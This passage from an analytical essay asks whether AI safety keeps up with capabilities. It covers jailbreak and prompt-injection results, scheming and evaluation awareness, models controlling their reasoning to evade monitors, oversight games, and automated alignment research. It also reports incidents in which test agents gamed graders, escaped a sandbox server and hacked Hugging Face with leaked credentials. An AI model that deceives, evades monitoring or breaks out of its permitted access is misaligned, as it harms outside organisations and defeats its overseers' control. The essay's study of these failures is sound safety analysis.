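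Biological misuse is also among the areas that developers defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. The strength of safeguards also varies between developers, with some recent models lasting 30 minutes and others five hours. The institute found much less progress on open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

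The institute has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested. Jailbreaks are failures of adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving safely when someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers showed the same weakness in image classifiers in 2013, when they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier misidentify a picture. Nobody has found a general solution since. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it".

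Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol, but some attacks still succeed. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, that redirects the agent from its task. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. The security company Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 attacks of its own. It estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts would have a 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and an 8.5% chance against Astra, a threefold improvement. The improvement was smaller in the outside test, though the two tests count success differently.

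Even a very low failure rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can reduce this risk by detecting and banning persistent attackers, provided the model runs on their own computers.

Imperfect safeguards can still give governments and companies time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available. But the delay is limited, because the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly, and some later models may have weak safeguards or none.

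### Safety scores that rise with capability

The UK AI Security Institute found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. More capable models did slightly better, but Davies attributes most of the improvement in jailbreak resistance to companies' deliberate investment. Researchers had once thought that greater capability might be enough for models to recognize and refuse harmful requests.

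Ren, Basart and colleagues had already asked the same question about dozens of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They suspected that some of these benchmarks mostly measured general capability, so a company could raise its safety score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing".

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models and served as each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of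 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
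| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | It resists the attacks | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −46% to −53% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
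| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −81% to −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. For a solutionist this is partly good news, because the properties those benchmarks measure should improve as a by-product of ordinary progress. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that would remain in larger models. The benchmarks that tracked capability mostly tested knowledge, including knowledge of ethics. Scores on tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters the user, did not improve in the same way. Knowledge useful for weapons almost inevitably grows with capability, since a model that learns more biology also learns more of the dangerous parts.

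The study compared different companies' models at one time, so its correlations reflect the training methods then in use as well as capability. Its strongest chat models, such as Llama 3 70B, are far behind today's. It left out several areas that lacked established benchmarks, including transparency and hidden behaviours planted in a model. A low correlation with capability also doesn't establish that a benchmark measures safety well. The paper calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" because verbal arguments were bad at predicting which benchmarks would track capability. Those poor predictions are a good reason to measure the correlation, but they don't refute the theorists' main fears.

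Later data from the UK institute support Ren and colleagues' main finding on jailbreaks. Robustness has a weakly positive relationship with capability in the institute's data and a weakly negative one in the 2024 data, so both suggest that capability does little for robustness. The institute measured capability with a science test called GPQA. The GPQA paper had recommended the test for experiments on overseeing advanced AI, but Ren and colleagues found that it had a 78% correlation with general capability.

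### Training models not to scheme

Some of the most serious worries concern scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) reported a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another requires the model to report any violation.

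The researchers tested the models in 26 evaluations that other people had built separately from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, both about thirtyfold reductions. This is strong evidence that developers can reduce a dangerous behaviour before it causes serious harm, and that the improvement can carry over to unfamiliar tests. Rare but serious failures remained.

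The training reduced deception much less in conversations that represented ordinary use of ChatGPT, where it fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

The usual way to improve a model is to train it until the unwanted behaviour disappears. With scheming, the behaviour might disappear because the model has become honest or because it has learned to hide its dishonesty, and developers can't tell which from a test that records only the model's actions. This is a problem for Rohin Shah's argument that developers will learn from small failures, because training those failures away could also remove the signs that a model is scheming.

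### Models that recognize tests

Another explanation for the large reduction in covert actions is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score is a less reliable measure of how it will behave in real use.

The anti-scheming study tested this by editing the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, and rarer when they added such remarks. Recognizing the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour. The models also became more aware of tests after the anti-scheming training, so part of the 30-fold reduction may not carry over to real use.

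Models' awareness of being tested also rose during ordinary training intended only to improve capability. OpenAI therefore expects more capable models to recognize tests more often, unless developers change how they train them. Developers could build more realistic tests, but a more capable model may notice subtler clues that it is being tested.

A year later, Apollo tested Astra and found higher rates of evaluation awareness. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some behaviour OpenAI presents as better aligned could be a warning sign.

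A model's ability to recognize a test doesn't prove that it would behave badly outside it. The best check is to use realistic work, and OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, a smaller improvement than the fivefold reduction in the office tests. The anti-scheming study also found a larger gain in artificial tests than in realistic conversations. Evaluation awareness could explain both differences, although the tests also differed in other ways.

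### Reading a model's reasoning

If behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, developers can look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought. Companies use other AI models to read it and alert people to signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring is one of the main defences against deceptive systems, but it works only if the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing.

In March 2026, the evidence was reassuring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that tested whether 13 models could follow simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the models could not do so reliably. If a model can't control its reasoning when asked to, it probably can't easily disguise it either.

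That reassurance was out of date by September. The trade publication Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of how well a model controls its chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to underperform on a test and avoid detection, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

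OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks fewer rules than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong post, quotes a passage from the system card that also reports a decline in the company's standard monitoring tests, where the model isn't told to hide anything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that the decline holds across most lengths of output.

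A model that misbehaves less can still cause more undetected harm if monitoring gets worse. If an older model commits 100 serious violations a year and monitors catch 90%, 10 go undetected. If a newer model commits 50 but monitors catch 60%, 20 go undetected. These numbers are invented because nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the real ones. OpenAI may not be able to either, because it identified misbehaviour in its coding simulation by judging the model's chain of thought. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore come from the model revealing less in its reasoning rather than misbehaving less.

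One possible cause is Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about the effect on Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told OpenAI's chief scientist that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

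A change that makes AI models more efficient could remove a safety method that companies already use. In the 2025 anti-scheming study, OpenAI urged developers to keep models' reasoning transparent until they had better methods.

Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity rather than in its words, are one candidate to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute tested probes on models that it had told to underperform. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the models' words became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both methods lost accuracy. Probes are therefore a promising but not yet proven substitute.

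### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Developers will eventually need to check AI systems on tasks that the systems do better than people. Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker supervisors, human or AI, to check the work of stronger AI systems. Early results were encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on difficult questions than either the people or the assistant alone, though the assistant was not trying to deceive them.

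Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger system is trying to win. They had models of different abilities play four games, with an overseer on one side and an adversary on the other:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposing debaters is right.
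- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for hidden faults in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

They gave each model a separate rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the probability p that the overseer wins is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the overseer and adversary have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when the adversary is 200 points ahead, 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800 points.

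The researchers then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's rating rose faster with general ability than the adversary's did. This supports the optimist's view, because oversight gets easier if both sides improve equally. In Backdoor Code, the adversary's rating rose faster. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working fault, but they were no better at hiding it.

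Developers might also use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed for the chain to work. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides have equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. If the adversary's general ability is 1,000 points higher, it is 600 points ahead in the game, and a single check succeeds only 3% of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, the overseer is 200 points ahead at every step, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and all five succeed 25% of the time. If the adversary is only 400 points stronger, the chain needs two such steps, and both succeed 58% of the time. The chain helps a great deal, but it becomes less likely to succeed as the total gap grows.

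The results for the actual games were worse. For an adversary 400 points stronger in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, even with the best number of steps. The rate in Debate was 51.7%, but a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

These figures aren't forecasts of whether people will control a superintelligence. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and describing an escape in a game is much easier than carrying one out. The estimates for chains also assume that the steps are independent, but one mistaken overseer could mislead all the later ones. Real overseers might have advantages that the games left out, such as the power to restrict what the stronger system can do. The general result, that oversight depends on the gap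 in ability between the two sides, is more useful than the exact percentages. A developer can therefore make oversight easier by keeping each new model close in ability to one it already trusts.

Even a very reliable method could eventually fail if developers have to use it repeatedly. If each use had a 1% chance of permanent failure, the chance that the method was still working would fall to about half after 69 uses.

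### Safety properties that move in different directions

More capable models tend to be better at following instructions, avoiding factual errors and recognizing moral norms. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak likewise finds that more capable models are better aligned, though not by enough for the higher stakes. Resistance to jailbreaks has improved mainly where developers have worked on it, and the same may be true of models' respect for restrictions. Progress also makes safety harder in some ways, because more capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon, and they seem to be getting better at recognizing tests and controlling what their reasoning reveals.

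A single safety score would hide these differences. In the 2024 study, capability had a correlation of 82% with recognition of moral norms and −67% with resistance to sycophancy. Averaging the two gives about 8%, which would make these strong relationships look negligible.

An average is also misleading when an attacker can choose what to target. The model that Davies described lasted five hours against biological requests and ten minutes against other harmful ones. The average is more than two and a half hours, but someone who wants help with fraud needs only ten minutes.

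## Whether AI systems can do the safety research themselves

Resistance to jailbreaks has improved mainly where people worked on it, and few people do such work. If AI systems could do it, each gain in capabilities would also add to the labour available for safety. This is the best reason any version of solutionism gives to expect fixes to speed up along with the dangers. In the queue of hazards described earlier, faster development lowered the total risk only if each fix also took less time. Automated alignment research, which is done largely by AI systems, could shorten that time.

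### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI systems to build more capable ones, which then help to build the next. The safety loop has four steps:

1. Developers have an AI system that they can use safely.
2. They put it to work on safety, for example by having it design training methods or look for faults in other models.
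3. The results allow them to use a more capable system safely.
4. That system does better safety research, and the cycle repeats.

The plan succeeds if the safety loop outpaces the capabilities loop or helps people restrain it. Beyond alignment, AI systems could repair insecure software, watch for other AI systems operating without permission, forecast risks, and help governments check that everyone is keeping an agreement to slow down.

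Using AI systems for safety research can work only if they are able to do useful safety work before they are too dangerous to use for it. Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the range of ability in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

The sweet spot for using AI systems in safety research begins when they become useful enough, at capability level U, and ends when they become too dangerous, at level D. If capabilities grow by g a year, it lasts (D − U)/g years. For example, if D is 20 points above U on some scale and capabilities grow by 15 points a year, developers have 16 months. If AI doubles the speed of progress, they have eight. Better precautions lengthen this period by raising D, and AI systems can help with those too.

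Carlsmith suggests that if people can slow AI down only for a limited time, they might do best to use that time in the "sweet spot", when each extra month yields the most safety research. He also warns that developers who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment may not do so, and that earlier slowdowns might have given them useful practice.

D may also be lower than U, in which case there is no sweet spot. Some critics think that AI systems will be unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, went further in early 2024 and held that humanity should first enhance human intelligence. A commenter on his essay argued that survival also depends on every leading developer keeping its systems within safe limits. Even if a careful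 company used its sweet spot well, a rival could advance past its own.

In April 2025, Carlsmith described automating alignment research as "a real shot" with many ways to fail, but he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on it now. Boaz Barak is less optimistic and doubts that AI will be a "magic bullet" for alignment.

OpenAI made the first large commitment to the idea. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It gave the team four years to work out how to align superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Leike said his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The plan lasted ten months, so its end is little evidence of whether automated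 alignment research can work, but it does support one of Carlsmith's practical worries, that companies won't invest enough in it.

### Repairing known failures

By 2026, AI agents were good enough for a direct test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, openly available models. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

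| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something under pressure that it has the knowledge to recognize as false |
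| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure simultaneously for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again.

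The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would get a share of 0.5. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which, unlike an ordinary average, is zero if any share is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

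The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison when another AI system probed the models in open-ended conversations. But they did not eliminate it, and in two of the sycophancy runs, for instance, the full team of agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

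For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour and each researcher $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

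The researchers acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People got one attempt and never saw a result, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the best would look about five points better than it was. The geometric mean also put single attempts at a disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

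Another experiment came closer to Carlsmith's safety loop, in which a trusted system helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the same kind of automated audit the researchers used for this comparison, and alignment covers much more than ten failures.

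Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their method needs a benchmark, so it can't repair a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure.

### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and chips for experiments.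 The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one fault in the software that ran the agents. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the original authors, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Another run on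 one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers, knew that an AI system had written both. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world slowly. But the graders complained about basic faults, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge. More capable models have come out since, and the researchers planned to repeat the test on some of them.

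The two studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and their results are consistent. The agents did well when people had already decided what to measure and could score each attempt within an hour or so, but badly when the agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

### Whether anyone can check the results

That difference matters more for safety than for capabilities. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Safety researchers can't let a possibly dangerous system have the chance to do serious harm just to see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. These judgments are often wrong. In most of science, later work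 exposes the mistake, but here a company might already have released the system by then.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI systems could produce convincing but false assurances of safety without intending to deceive. Developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for, and they can produce far more research than people have time to check.

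People can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the studies are worthless, the probability is about 5%, some 50 times higher. Studies by copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share a hidden assumption.

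Solutionists can reply that much useful safety work is easy to check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks fixed in advance can show whether a method works. AI systems might also help with the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found, which suggests that AI systems may learn to judge research before they can produce it. But both papers under review were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

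To measure the problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished projects whose results the agents have never seen, or on tasks that an expert can check but the supervisor can't. Researchers could also look for better methods of scalable oversight, although in the game experiments described earlier, oversight became less reliable as the gap in ability grew. The paper is an argument about what could go wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

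### Whether capabilities research speeds up more

The same agents can do capabilities research, which may benefit sooner because its results are easier to measure. Suppose a capabilities project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work that a computer can check and 10 on judgment. A safety project also takes 100 days, but with 60 spent on checkable work and 40 on judgment. If AI cuts the checkable work to a tenth of the time and judgment takes as long as before, the capabilities project takes 19 days and the safety project takes 46, so safety falls further behind even though both are faster.

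Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the capabilities loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. In their main calculation, it would do so if three numbers multiplied together came to more than 1:

- The return to research is the growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms divided by the growth in research effort. The economists put it at about 1, because they estimate that both triple each year.
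- The boost from AI is the proportion by which research becomes more productive when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rough estimate from engineers' reports is 9%, or 0.09.
- The gain from better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the index each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The boost from AI would have to reach about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration isn't sustaining itself yet, but they think the boost has been growing.

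The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. In one estimate they list, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. With the other numbers unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even below this threshold, safety falls behind capabilities whenever it gets the smaller boost.

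AI companies have published figures that suggest a large productivity boost, but these are self-reported and mostly measure activity. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding agent. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimated that one model had made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

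In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

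OpenAI sorts its agents' work by stage, such as design or coding, but doesn't separate safety research from the rest, so its figures can't show how much of the labour goes to safety. The company hopes that automated researchers will help to solve alignment, but writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise acknowledges that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control.

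One solutionist reply is that capabilities research may run short of chips before safety research does. Companies need large amounts of computing power to test ideas for more capable models, so a shortage could hold them back however many AI researchers they have. By contrast, each experiment by Chen and colleagues took half an hour on one chip. This advantage may not last, because the more serious failures might appear only when an agent works for days. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

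The other reply is that companies can choose how to use their AI labour. They could assign more of it to safety, or pause capabilities work while safety research catches up. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a partial pause won't shift effort to safety by itself. When the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company that wants to shift effort towards safety would have to decide where the freed computing power goes.

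### Whether the researcher can be trusted

An AI system with its own goals might deliberately do poor safety research while doing good work on capabilities, because safety research might expose or correct it. Carlsmith calls this differential sabotage. It could happen even well within the sweet spot, since a system far too weak to overpower humanity could still leave a flaw in a safety test.

The experiments found a more ordinary kind of dishonesty. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents tended to abandon attractive claims that the evidence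 didn't support.

This is mildly reassuring, but the monitor's count excludes any cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the evaluation. The monitor also read the agents' chains of thought, which may reveal less in newer models such as Astra. The agents and the monitor that approved their code were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they could share blind spots.

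Developers can check an AI system's research by keeping the final tests out of its reach, as Chen and colleagues did, and by having a different model review its work. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Developers would then know, before relying on such research, which errors reviewers miss.

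These precautions work best when the AI researcher is not much more capable than whoever checks it. The safety loop is supposed to preserve that condition by increasing capability in small steps, with each system helping to assess the next. But no earlier AI system can help assess the first one, so people have to establish that it isn't scheming, using tests that models are getting better at recognizing as tests.

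## What incidents with real systems show

Solutionism relies on a cycle in which a failure appears, people notice and fix it, and it does not return. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' computers, and the companies published enough dates to check how the cycle worked.

| Failure | Happened | Developer noticed | Public learned | Response | Similar failure later |
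|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into an internal server and reach the internet | May to early July | Late May, June 27 and July 5 | August 26 | Repairs on July 5–6 | July 8 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19–20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | Tests stopped, training paused, monitoring extended | September 20 |
| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | By September 25 | September 25 | Warnings to the agencies | Not known |
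| OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | September 20 | Apparently the same day | Late September | 11-day pause | Not known |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Some tests and training paused | Not known |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to May 8. It had unintentionally given an agent in training a task that required files from the internet, which the agent was not allowed to reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents then began leaving one another notes on the server, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time.

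On June 26, agents taking a set of hacking tests gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents carried on until the server failed on July 4. Responders then discovered how far the break-in had gone, took the server offline and made repairs. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another flaw in the same software and were online again.

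The agents were looking for answers to the tests and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. They got in with passwords and keys that people had accidentally exposed online, ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Fortune (2026), they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, 12 days after they escaped, and only because agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert on July 19.

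Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had found the agents' improvised message board by June 27, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand its significance when they approved the repairs in July.

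Those repairs also left the main cause in place, because closing one route to the internet did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for another. The 898 hacking exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also taught the agents to cheat. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack.

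OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the attack, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the exercise when they ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses in its products. Like the alternative to leaded petrol, this better safeguard existed before the harm but was not used where it was needed.

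METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, independently examined the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked on every exercise, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. OpenAI had defined the incident as running from July 7 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and June.

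### Two pauses and a shelved model

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model mainly responsible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

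OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on training runs and staff use of its most advanced models and had not covered every test. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

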